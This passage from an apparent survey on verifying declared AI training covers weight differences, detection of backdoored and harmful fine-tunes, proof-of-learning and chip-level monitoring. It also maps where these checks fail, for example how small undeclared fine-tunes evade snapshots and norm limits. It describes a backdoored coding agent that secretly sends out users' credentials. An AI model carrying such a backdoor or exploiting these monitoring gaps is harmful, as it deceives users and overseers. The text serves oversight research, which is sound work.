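A sparse difference doesn't prove that the Operator used reinforcement learning, because a low learning rate or imprecise storage of the weights can also produce one. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that 32-bit updates can change every weight, while the share that changes in bfloat16 grows with the learning rate. A Verifier should therefore ask for the 32-bit copy, because the 16-bit copy may not show most of the changes from a short run. The 16-bit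 copy is still enough to show that a supposedly frozen model has changed. If 1% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model change, that is 70 million weights, and a change to any one of them changes the fingerprint.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the training software they examined already keeps its running totals in 32 bits. They argue that something must also steer the visible changes towards particular weights. They compared which weights had changed in one layer of five models, which different developers had made from the same 1.5-billion-weight model using different data and reinforcement-learning methods. For any two runs, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either had changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. If the location of the changes depends mostly on the starting model, a Verifier can learn little from it about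 whether the Operator used the declared data.

### The rank of full fine-tuning and of LoRA

LoRA is easier to recognise, even if an Operator adds the product BA to the original weights and hands over only the sum. If B has 16 columns, the weight change ΔW still has at most 16 independent directions, apart from rounding. A Verifier who was told to expect full fine-tuning but finds 16 strong directions in every matrix has good reason to question that account.

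*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found a difference in the complete weight matrices as well. After LoRA, W₁ often had strong singular vectors unlike any in the original model. These "intruder dimensions" were largely absent after full fine-tuning, even when the two methods performed equally well on the task.

With full fine-tuning, ΔW has nearly the maximum rank. Mukherjee and colleagues measured 99.2–99.8% of the maximum after reinforcement learning. Altaf shows that a matrix of random numbers reaches 99.6% on a similar count, so a high rank alone is weak evidence that training made small changes everywhere. The table gives three of Altaf's measures for a Qwen model with half a billion weights. All are averages over matrices, and "energy" means the sum of squared entries.

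| Source of ΔW | Directions at least 1% as strong as the top one | Stable rank, share of maximum | Energy in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Wikipedia with scrambled word order | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Random numbers | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

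The count in the first column is nearly the same for fine-tuning and noise, but the stable rank of the instruction run is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The two measures differ because fine-tuning moves the weights strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and the count includes strong and weak directions equally.

The table is less useful to a Verifier who wants to know what the Operator trained on, because instructions, Wikipedia and code give almost the same numbers. Altaf also ran DPO with half of the preference labels swapped at random, so that the labels taught the model nothing, and the weight difference had the same shape as with the real labels. The amount of training mattered more. Training on 2.5 to 2.7 times as much code raised the stable rank by 2 percentage points, while repeating a run with a new random seed and new data of the same kind changed it by about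 0.1 points.

### Checking which model came from which

Before examining how training changed a model, the Verifier should check that the later checkpoint comes from the earlier one. Altaf checks this with cosine similarity, which multiplies the two sets of weights entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both norms. The result is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 if the models are unrelated.

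For seven pairs of published base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the cosine similarity between the two models' weights was at least 0.99. If the weights have equal norms, the distance between them is at most about 14% of that norm. Models fine-tuned for mathematics and code on far more data had cosины between 0.20 and 0.60, which correspond to distances of roughly 90–126% of the norm under the same assumption.

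The check found a discrepancy in OLMo 2 1B, an unusually open language model with published data and intermediate checkpoints. One release of its supervised fine-tuned version had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its base model, so the two didn't share a starting point. Altaf eventually found the likely parent on another branch, with a cosine of 0.995. There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead, and Altaf hasn't confirmed the cause with the developers. But a Verifier comparing the first two files would have measured a meaningless ΔW. The Verifier couldn't have detected the error from the shape of ΔW, because its stable rank was 4.4 times lower than that of noise, much like a genuine fine-tune's.

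Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen's *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2025) reconstructs family trees of models from their weights. The distance between two models suggests whether they are related, but it is the same in both directions, so it can't show which is the parent. To identify the parent, they used kurtosis, a measure sensitive to outliers, because they found that the number of outlier weights tends to grow while a model learns from broad data and shrink while it specialises. The method then looks for the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

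This test could help a Verifier who suspects that the Operator has passed off a trained model as the original. But the Verifier must know which kind of training took place, because the two kinds change kurtosis in opposite directions. Since kurtosis depends strongly on a few extreme weights, an Operator who expects the test might also be able to shift it without changing the model much. The test is better suited to distinguishing between poorly documented models than to catching an Operator who carefully hides the training.

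Weights can also reveal how much data went into a fine-tuning run. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), Salama, Kahana and colleagues studied image generators fine-tuned with LoRA. The norm and singular values of the LoRA matrices varied with the number of training images, and the best predictor of that number was off by 0.36 images on average. People often fine-tune image generators on a handful of pictures, so this result doesn't show that a Verifier could distinguish 10,000 training texts from 11,000.

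### Reading behaviour from the direction of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that the strongest singular vectors of the weight change ΔW correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added. They take the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model runs, their program measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with each direction and tracks the range of these measurements on ordinary conversations. It flags a new prompt if the measurement for any direction falls outside that direction's range.

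The program was tested on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In nine set-ups, it flagged 93–100% of the triggered responses and less than 1% of ordinary ones, without being given any examples of the backdoor. On models that their developers had trained to forget a topic, it detected 36–95% of questions about that topic.

The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular behaviour in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at which texts activated them in popular instruction-tuned models and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji use and, unexpectedly, prompt-writing for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed that OLMo's published training data contained related examples. A Verifier could similarly check a declared fine-tune and ask the Operator about any direction with no obvious source in the declared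 dataset.

The method requires the original model, and someone has to run the fine-tuned model on suitable text. It might also miss behaviour encoded in the many weak directions. A strong direction is not always meaningful. In Altaf's experiments, fine-tuning on text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated change.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, infer what a model was trained to do without running it. They distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests from fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. Their method, TRACE, works in three steps:

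1. Fine-tune the original model several times on purely harmful examples and several times on purely harmless ones, and average the ΔW of each group. Call the averages μ_C and μ_N.
2. Approximate the unknown ΔW as a × μ_C + b × μ_N, choosing the values of a and b that fit best without letting either go below zero.
3. Compute the score a / (a + b).

The score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.986 on four models with seven to eight billion weights. To test whether the score depended only on the topic of the prompts, the researchers trained pairs of models on identical prompts, using answers that complied for one model and answers that refused for the other. The score still distinguished the two models.

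They also tested how well the size of ΔW alone separates harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Size alone scored between 0.64 and 0.74 in four settings, while TRACE scored 0.91 in one and at least 0.98 in the other three. An adaptation of the singular-vector approach from *Watch the Weights* scored 0.57–0.66, though Zhong and Raghunathan designed the original to flag prompts, not to classify whole models.

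TRACE comes closest to what a Verifier needs when fine-tuning is declared but its content is in doubt. Four to eight reference runs of each kind were nearly as good as sixteen. Most of the test runs were small, with 100 examples and LoRA on only two kinds of matrix, and scores became less reliable when less than a tenth of the data was harmful. The larger obstacle is that the Verifier has to know what to look for, because reference models have to be trained for a specific behavior, such as harmful compliance, and can't cover everything an Operator might leave out. The score also reflects the mixture of data rather than the amount. Making the dataset four times larger hardly changed it, so it wouldn't reveal that an Operator had trained on more data of the same mixture than it declared.

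### How much drift is too much?

An obvious alternative is to measure how far the weights moved and raise an alarm if they moved too far. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) describe the kind of backdoor this alarm would need to catch. They fine-tuned models to work as software assistants that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned versions also learned a backdoor. On at least 99.6% of requests where the system date was in 2026, they sent the user's credentials to an outsider without mentioning it. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on 18 ordinary benchmarks.

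Pallakonda and colleagues compared each model with its base, matrix by matrix, and kept the largest KS distance:

| Model | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

At both model sizes, the poisoned model's weights had changed more. The poisoned models had been trained on twice as many examples, but the gap remained when the researchers compared checkpoints after the same number of optimiser steps.

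The comparison works only within a row. The clean 8B model drifted more than four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so any fixed limit that catches the poisoned model would also flag the clean one. To interpret 0.0067, Pallakonda and colleagues needed a clean model trained with the same recipe on the same data without the poisoned half. A Verifier who starts from the Operator's Declaration would have to train that model too. The researchers didn't test what happens if the declared recipe is slightly wrong, and the learning rate affects the weights so strongly that even a small inaccuracy might produce a gap of this size.

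They also don't report how much drift varies between clean runs. With a single clean model for each size, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. A ratio of 2.20 would be strong evidence if clean runs differed by 5%, and weak evidence if they sometimes differed by a factor of two.

A declared learning rate and number of steps set some limit on how far weights can move, and the Verifier could calculate that limit without a matched model. An Operator who secretly adds extra data to a run without adding steps would stay within the limit, as the poisoned models presumably did.

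### The dispute over weight distance and behaviour

Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, objects to using weight distance as the main measure. The paper is about models that keep learning while in use, for example at a bank whose regulator has approved a particular version. Such a regulator cares whether the model's behavior has changed, and behavior may change little after a large move in the weights or a lot after a small one.

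Nagaraj proposes to record three things instead: a measure of behavioural change, a hash of the weights, and a timestamp. To get the measure, both parties agree on a fixed set of inputs. For each input, the program compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to every possible output and adds up the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

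δ = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new).

Each hash covers the current weights, the previous hash and the latest batch of training data, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. When Nagaraj altered the third set of weights in a chain of ten by 0.01, all eight hashes from that point on changed. To save space, the program adds an entry only when the accumulated δ passes a threshold, so it adds none for a model that never changes.

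The objection is right in principle. In the two-by-two example, the same ΔW changed the output for one input but not for another. In some networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out would leave every output unchanged, even though the relative distance would be very large.

Nagaraj's own experiment is much less convincing. It uses a classifier with 24 weights and moves them by the same distance in two directions, either along the gradient or at right angles to it:

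| Distance moved | Divergence, right angle | Divergence, along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.076 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.494 |
| 1.0 | 0.837 | 2.004 |

Distance affects the divergence far more than direction does. Moving ten times as far along the gradient raises the divergence about a hundredfold, while direction changes it by a factor of about 2.3. Every longer move in the table has a larger divergence than every shorter one, regardless of direction. Weight distance therefore ranks these changes perfectly by their effect on behaviour unless the distances are equal, although Nagaraj concludes that it fails to rank changes this way.

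Experiments on real language models provide better evidence for the objection. Altaf added random numbers to a model's weights, scaled to match the size of the change from real post-training. In one case this cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%, whereas real post-training is supposed to make the model better. A model with hundreds of millions of weights can change in far more directions than one with 24, so direction probably matters much more than Nagaraj's factor of 2.3 suggests. This is consistent with the experiments by Bao and colleagues, in which size alone gave a modest AUROC of 0.64–0.74.

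But behavioural divergence can also miss changes, because it covers only the inputs in the reference set. A backdoor triggered by a particular date would barely register unless one of the inputs contained that date, and the Operator, who knows the set, could check this in advance. With the SilentCall models, for example, standard benchmarks did not separate the poisoned models from the clean ones, while the crude KS distance did, at least with a matched model for comparison. The Verifier also again has to trust the Operator if the Operator's own software calculates δ.

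Which measurement the Verifier needs depends largely on what the Operator promised. If the Operator promised to keep the model frozen, comparing hashes is enough to show whether the weights changed, and the Verifier needs neither distance nor divergence. If the Operator declared a fine-tuning plan, the Verifier needs to know whether the Operator followed it, which a harmless-looking δ doesn't show. Divergence is most useful for judging how serious a change is after the hash has revealed it.

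### A change of data partway through training

An Operator might also follow the declared plan for a while and then switch to other data. It would help if checkpoints from before and after the switch were recognisably different.

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) sounds like a test of this. Gogulapati treated the weights leading into each neuron as a point in space and tracked how the points formed clusters and loops during training. The experiment used 15 small networks trained to recognise pictures of clothing. Five had correct labels, five had fixed random labels, and five had random labels that changed after every pass through the data.

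None of the networks switched from one kind of label to another, so the experiment can't show what a switch would look like. The networks with changing labels had them from the start and never did better than guessing, so they are very different from a language model that is learning normally when someone adds undeclared data.

The topological measurements didn't separate the three groups especially well either. Using only the first five passes through the data, a classifier based on them assigned 60.0% of the networks to the right group, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A classifier based on ordinary quantities, such as the loss, the size of the gradients and the norm of the weights, assigned 66.7% correctly, a difference of one network out of 15. None of the planned comparisons was statistically significant, and none could have been, because the smallest possible p-value with five networks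 per group was 0.0625.

A proper test would train pairs of language models from the same checkpoint on the same declared data, switch the data for one model in each pair halfway through, and compare how the weights move afterwards. It would also need several pairs whose models differ only in random seed, so that the Verifier knows how much two honest runs vary.

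## Checking a declared training history against saved weights

A Verifier who has the declared data and code as well as two checkpoints can rerun the declared training from the first checkpoint and see whether it ends at the second, without having to guess how much drift is normal. Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to rerun only a small part. They also need some assurance that the record the Operator hands over describes the training the chips actually did.

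### From a chip's memory to a training record

The monitoring scheme by Shavit mentioned in the first section starts on the chip. Operators split large models across many chips, so each chip holds only one piece of the weights, called a shard. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the shard in its memory to the Operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the shard, which it either keeps on the chip or signs and sends to a server that the Verifier trusts.
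2. The Operator keeps a record of every training run, with the data in order, the code and settings, the random seed and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They compare serial numbers with a registry of chip owners, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the Operator must produce the matching shard and a training record that leads to it.
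5. The Verifier repeats parts of the recorded training, and checks whether the training was allowed.

A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same shard. The Operator therefore can't use the record of a different, harmless run to explain a snapshot.

The last step would normally expose data and weights that the Operator wants to keep secret. Shavit suggests doing it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The Operator loads the data there, the cluster checks it against hashes that the Operator submitted earlier, and the Verifier learns only whether the record passed.

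Shavit presents this as a design with open problems. For example, the firmware has to identify which part of memory contains the weights, and different training programs put them in different places. With LoRA, a snapshot would have to include the small added matrices to show any change.

### How many chips inspectors have to examine

Suppose the Operator owns C chips that each perform a operations per day, and carries out a forbidden run of H operations over T days. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). If chips log f snapshots a day on average, a chip that took part has logged at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fT). One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability

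q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

All of s inspections fail with probability (1 − q)^s. If inspectors make one round of visits every T days and want to succeed with probability p, they need

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

H counts only the operations after the run has broken the rule, because earlier snapshots prove nothing.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. For a run of that size, Shavit assumes that the Operator has 100,000 H100s running at full speed, that each logs a snapshot every ten days on average, and that T is 30 days. The run then occupies about 121 chips, and q is about 0.00115. For a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run, inspectors have to examine about 2,000 chips a month, or 24,300 a year. For Chinchilla, which took almost twice as much computing to train, the number falls to 13,300 a year.

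Larger runs are even easier to monitor. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 FLOP, which is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The formula gives a very different answer for the nine-minute fine-tuning run from the first section. Its 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP would take a single H100 about 70 minutes at full speed, or 0.049 chip-days. For such a short run, the chance that a participating chip logs a snapshot is roughly f times the running time, so

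q ≈ f × H/(aC) = 0.1 × 0.049 / 100,000 ≈ 4.9 × 10^−8.

Inspectors would need about 47 million inspections, but the Operator owns only 100,000 chips. Even if they examined every chip, they would usually find no snapshot. The expected number of snapshots during the whole run is 0.005, so there is a 99.5% chance that no chip logs one.

More frequent snapshots would fix this, but for a 90% chance that at least one snapshot captures the run, every chip would have to log about 47 a day, or one every half hour. Each snapshot stops a chip and may hold up all the others in a synchronised training run, which is why Shavit wants as few as possible. The Verifier would also need to see the hashes from every chip, which seems feasible only if the chips send them to the Verifier's server and inspectors visit a sample to look for tampering.

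### Repeating selected parts of a run

Shavit's fifth step builds on an idea from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), originally meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. A thief has the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them.

In this method, the Operator saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which training examples went into each batch. The Verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the recorded batches, and accepts the segment if the result is within a tolerance δ of the later checkpoint.

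The tolerance is necessary because even an honest repeat doesn't give exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network trained for 78,000 steps. Each repeat used the same starting weights and batches. In the table, a distance of 1 is the distance between two networks trained independently from different starting weights.

| What they repeated | Distance from the original result |
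|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with software settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 |

After 78,000 steps, the weights from a faithful repeat of a training run were almost as far from the original weights as those of an unrelated network. A Verifier therefore can't check a long run by repeating the whole run and comparing only the final weights. Over shorter segments, the error stayed small enough to be useful, and one checkpoint per pass through the data was sufficient. The settings that reduce randomness also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

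Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so Jia and colleagues require a "chain of trust", in which those weights have a verified record too. If the Operator claims that training started from random weights, the Verifier can test the claim with the KS statistic from the previous section. In ResNet-20, at least one layer no longer looked random after an average of seven training steps, when the network's accuracy was still only 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

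Selecting the largest weight changes makes sense for ownership disputes, where a thief has to invent a path to the final weights and may leave a large gap in it. It is less suitable for finding undeclared fine-tuning. A short run with a low learning rate changes the weights little, so the Verifier might never select the segment that contains it.

### Why an honest repeat ends somewhere else

Computers round after nearly every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

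A GPU splits each large multiplication among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), a primary source of numerical differences between GPUs is the way specialised units inside the chip add up numbers. Hardware and software details are often not fully known, so an auditor can't simply imitate them. Each difference is tiny, but training feeds the result of one step into the next, so the differences can accumulate.

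Later work found that forged records could pass early versions of proof-of-learning, partly because they could stay within the tolerance for these errors. One response is to remove the tolerance by making training exactly repeatable. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to exactly repeat training from one type of GPU on another.

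The Operator and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each intermediate computation, such as a layer of the network. Rounding removes most of the small differences between their GPUs. Occasionally a value lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The Operator therefore records the direction of rounding in these cases, and the auditor copies it.

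With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. They tested full training and fine-tuning, on an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. When honest runs produce identical weights, comparing hashes is enough to check them. The Operator and the auditor each combine the hashes of all their checkpoints into a single hash. If the two combined hashes differ, they can find the first checkpoint that doesn't match by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints.

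The auditor has to repeat the entire run, which takes a lot of compute for pretraining but little for a nine-minute fine-tune. Precision is probably the bigger obstacle. Developers train large models mostly in 16 bits for speed, and calculating in 64 bits is much slower.

### Tying a record to one dataset

An Operator who wants to hide training data has two advantages over a model thief: it knows the model's true history, and it can use extra computing to fabricate a false one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter standard. Invented checkpoints must fail the Verifier's tests, and the Operator must be unable to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights if the model were really trained on it.

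Their defence takes the choice of starting weights and data order away from the Operator. The Operator computes a random seed from the dataset itself,

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number that the Operator picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in one example changes the seed and with it the entire order. An Operator therefore can't design the data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when each example comes up.

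When training happens in stages, the Operator computes a new seed from each new dataset and continues from the existing weights. This would work for fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, but not for reinforcement learning, where the model produces the training data during the run and the seed can't be computed beforehand.

Choi and colleagues argue only informally that finding a second dataset is hard, and they describe their tests as an initial proposal rather than a proven method. Shavit's practical reason for optimism is that the Operator has to submit a record before knowing which tests the Verifier will run, and the Verifier can keep some tests secret.

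### Testing whether the model remembers the declared data

Repeating training is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a Verifier could apply to every segment. They found that a language model remembers its most recent training data slightly better than other text. They measure this for an example d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

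where the loss is high if the model predicts a text badly. M should rise at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d, and then slowly decline as the model forgets.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment's data was strongest at the checkpoint where that segment ended. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a data order they had not used.

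The same effect appeared in three published Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. It was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for a Verifier. It became weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and was hard to see in the last checkpoints of the smallest model, though still clear in those of the largest. Fine-tuning usually has a low learning rate as well, so the test may be weaker there, but the paper doesn't examine fine-tuning.

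Sampling 1% of the data was enough for most of these tests. The Verifier computes the loss on four such samples, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step. The Verifier therefore uses 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used in the original training.

A related test estimates how much of the declared data the Operator left out. It would help a client who suspects that a contractor skipped some of the training it was paid for. On GPT-2, the test reliably distinguished a complete segment from one missing 5% of its data, but it didn't work well on the smallest Pythia model.

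Neither test can find undeclared data. The Verifier can check whether the model has memorized a particular text, but doesn't know which undeclared texts to check.

### Looking for a jump in the weights

To find added data, Choi and colleagues return to weight drift. Neighbouring segments of a training run normally move the weights by similar distances, so a segment with a sudden jump deserves a closer look. The Verifier repeats the suspicious segments, along with some random ones that show how much honest segments vary. For each segment, the Verifier compares the repeated result Ŵ with the reported checkpoint W and divides the distance by the average distance that the two moved from the previous checkpoint W₀:

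error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖).

The researchers tested this by adding either 50% more web text or 5% more data, in the form of GitHub code, to one of GPT-2's 18 segments. The 5% is about 25 million tokens, not much more than the 10 million in the nine-minute example. As expected, the memory test did not detect the additions. But the affected segments stood out in a plot of weight changes, and repeating them gave results that were clearly further from the reported checkpoint than honest repeats were from each other. With the smallest Pythia model, repeating a segment detected an addition of about 3%.

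These results are promising, but they cover only data added during ordinary training at the declared learning rate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, or changes that barely move the weights. It therefore can't yet detect backdoors, which may need only a little data.

### How far declared training can move a weight

A Verifier can calculate roughly how much movement a Declaration allows. If m and v are Adam's running averages of a weight's gradient and squared gradient, each step changes the weight, apart from a correction early on, by

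η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Many developers add weight decay, which also shrinks a weight w by η × λ × |w| at each step, where λ is a small constant.

If |m| is no larger than √v, one step moves a weight by at most the learning rate η, plus the decay. Over a whole run, the weight can then move by at most the sum of the learning rates of all declared steps, plus the total decay.

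The condition |m| ≤ √v would always hold if both averages gave past steps the same importance, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. But Adam's average of squares usually reaches further back, so m can exceed √v when a gradient grows quickly. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the strict limit per step is R × η, plus decay, with

R = (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)).

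Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients fade from the two averages, and β₂ must be larger than β₁². R is about 1.16 with 0.9 and 0.95, which are common for language models, and about 7.3 with the usual software defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. But to reach 7.3, a gradient would have to grow by 11% at every step, or 34,000-fold over 100 steps. For most purposes, one learning rate per step is a reasonable limit on how far a weight can move.

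Suppose the Operator declares 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003. Each weight may then move by up to

1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3.

The Operator also fine-tunes the model for 500 undeclared steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. These steps can move each weight by at most

500 × 0.00001 = 0.005,

which is less than 2% of the declared allowance. (With λ = 0.1, weight decay over the declared steps would add only about 0.0006 for a weight of 0.02.)

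The allowance is also far larger than the distance a weight moves in a real run. A weight of 0.02 won't normally move by 0.3, because its gradient keeps changing direction. If each step moved the weight up or down at random, the declared steps would typically move it by √1,000 × 0.0003, or about 0.0095. The undeclared steps would move it by √500 × 0.00001, or about 0.0002.

A Verifier who knew the typical distance instead of the maximum would still struggle to detect the undeclared steps. Two random movements are usually nearly perpendicular, so their distances combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. In this example, the undeclared steps would increase the total distance by about 0.03%, which is probably less than the difference between two honest runs.

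A limit on the norm can reveal that an Operator trained far longer than declared, or with a much higher learning rate, but it will miss a small fine-tuning run inside pretraining.

### Finding the segment to repeat

Repeating a segment can reveal much smaller changes, because the Verifier compares the weights with a particular endpoint instead of a general allowance. Suppose the 500 undeclared steps came at the end of the segment with the 1,000 declared ones. Repeating only the declared steps would typically produce a result that differs from the reported checkpoint by 0.0002 per weight, or about 2.4% of the distance the segment covered. The Verifier would detect this difference if hardware errors over 1,000 steps stayed well below 2.4%. Shorter segments would make detection easier, and exact repetition would eliminate the hardware errors.

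However, the Verifier has to repeat a segment that contains undeclared training to find it. If a pretraining run has 1,000 segments and only one contains undeclared training, repeating ten at random gives a 1% chance of finding it. A 90% chance requires repeating 900.

Random checks work much better when violations are widespread. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment as at least

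1 − (1 − s)^k,

where s is the share of fabricated segments and k is the number that the Verifier repeats. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 22 checks give a 90% chance.

In SciCheck, the party that trains the model hands over a hash of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random draw then decides which segments the Verifier will repeat, so nobody can prepare those segments in advance. The researchers tested this, along with a separate check on gradient statistics, on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Depending on the network, the system wrongly rejected 0% to 4.4% of honest runs, and its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976. None of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, so catching fabricated runs depended on repeating segments.

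Checking the selected segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the Verifier also had to train a reference model, so the whole process took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the original training. That would be infeasible for pretraining a large language model.

Baker and colleagues consider running low-compute tests on every segment a more viable countermeasure to some false records than repeating a sample of segments. But only two such tests are available so far for small amounts of undeclared fine-tuning. The memory test can't detect unknown data, and the jump test works only if there is a visible jump. If the Operator declared that the model was in pretraining, there is currently no way to find the segment with the undeclared fine-tuning without heavy computation.

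### Shorter records and models in use

The search is unnecessary if the Operator declared a fine-tuning run with a fixed dataset. The Verifier can repeat the whole run, which in the example takes nine minutes on 64 A100s. The starting weights must match the hash of a checkpoint the Verifier has already accepted. If the repeated run then produces the reported weights, within the tolerance, the original run is unlikely to have used undeclared data.

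If the Operator declared the model frozen, the Verifier doesn't need a training record, because a changed hash is enough to show that the weights changed. Shavit's snapshots could also show whether the Operator is using the declared weights. If the Operator declares how it divides the model among its chips, the Verifier can compare each logged hash with the hash of the corresponding shard.

An operator can still fine-tune a separate copy and leave it out of every record. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. Serving the undeclared copy at scale would then itself be a violation, and serving lasts much longer than the training did.

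Suppose the Operator serves the copy for 30 days on 64 of its 100,000 H100s. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, each of the 64 will log about three in that time. Inspectors would need to examine about 3,800 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that served the copy, compared with 47 million inspections to catch the fine-tuning itself. If the Operator uses only eight chips, inspectors would need to examine about 30,000.

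## Proofs that weights changed only as declared

To repeat a training run, the Verifier or a neutral cluster needs access to the data and the weights. If the Operator refuses that access, it can still provide hashes, but comparing two hashes shows only whether a model changed, not how.

Two techniques can get around this. A zero-knowledge proof lets a Verifier check that a statement about hidden data is true without seeing the data. A trusted execution environment is a secure enclave of the kind mentioned earlier, which can also sign a report identifying the program it ran.

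The Operator can prove a property of the weight change, for example that two models' weights differ by a matrix of rank 8 or less. It can also prove that certain data and settings produced the new weights. The Verifier learns more from this second kind of proof, but it takes far more computation.

### Limits on the difference between two models

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, prove something about the result. The base model's developer publishes a commitment to its weights, and the Operator publishes one to the fine-tuned weights. These commitments work like the hash commitments described earlier, but they also let the Operator prove facts about the weights behind them. Both sides agree beforehand how each weight matrix may change. There are three kinds of limit, which Shang and Chen call drift classes:

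- The norm of the change stays below a bound ε.
- The change has at most rank r, as it would after LoRA.
- At most k weights change.

### Measuring a norm with random signs

The norm test relies on the fact that a few random sums reveal the size of a very long list of numbers. In the two-by-two example from the section on weight changes, ΔW had the entries 0.02, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, and its norm was 0.05. Give each entry a random sign and add them up:

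z = ±0.02 ± 0.01 ± 0.04 ± 0.02.

Four attempts might give sums of 0.09, 0.03, −0.05 and 0.01. The average of their squares is 0.0029, whose square root is 0.054, close to the true norm of 0.05. Over all 16 combinations of signs, the average square is exactly 0.0025, or 0.05². This is because squaring z gives the square of each entry plus products of different entries, and the products cancel out on average because their signs are random. The number of sums needed for a given precision hardly depends on the size of the matrix.

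In the protocol, the Operator computes m such sums. It then proves that they come from the committed models and that none exceeds the threshold

τ = ε × √(2 ln(2m/δ)),

where δ is the largest acceptable chance of rejecting an honest model. The signs have to be drawn after the Operator has committed to both models. Otherwise it could choose a large change that all the sums happen to miss.

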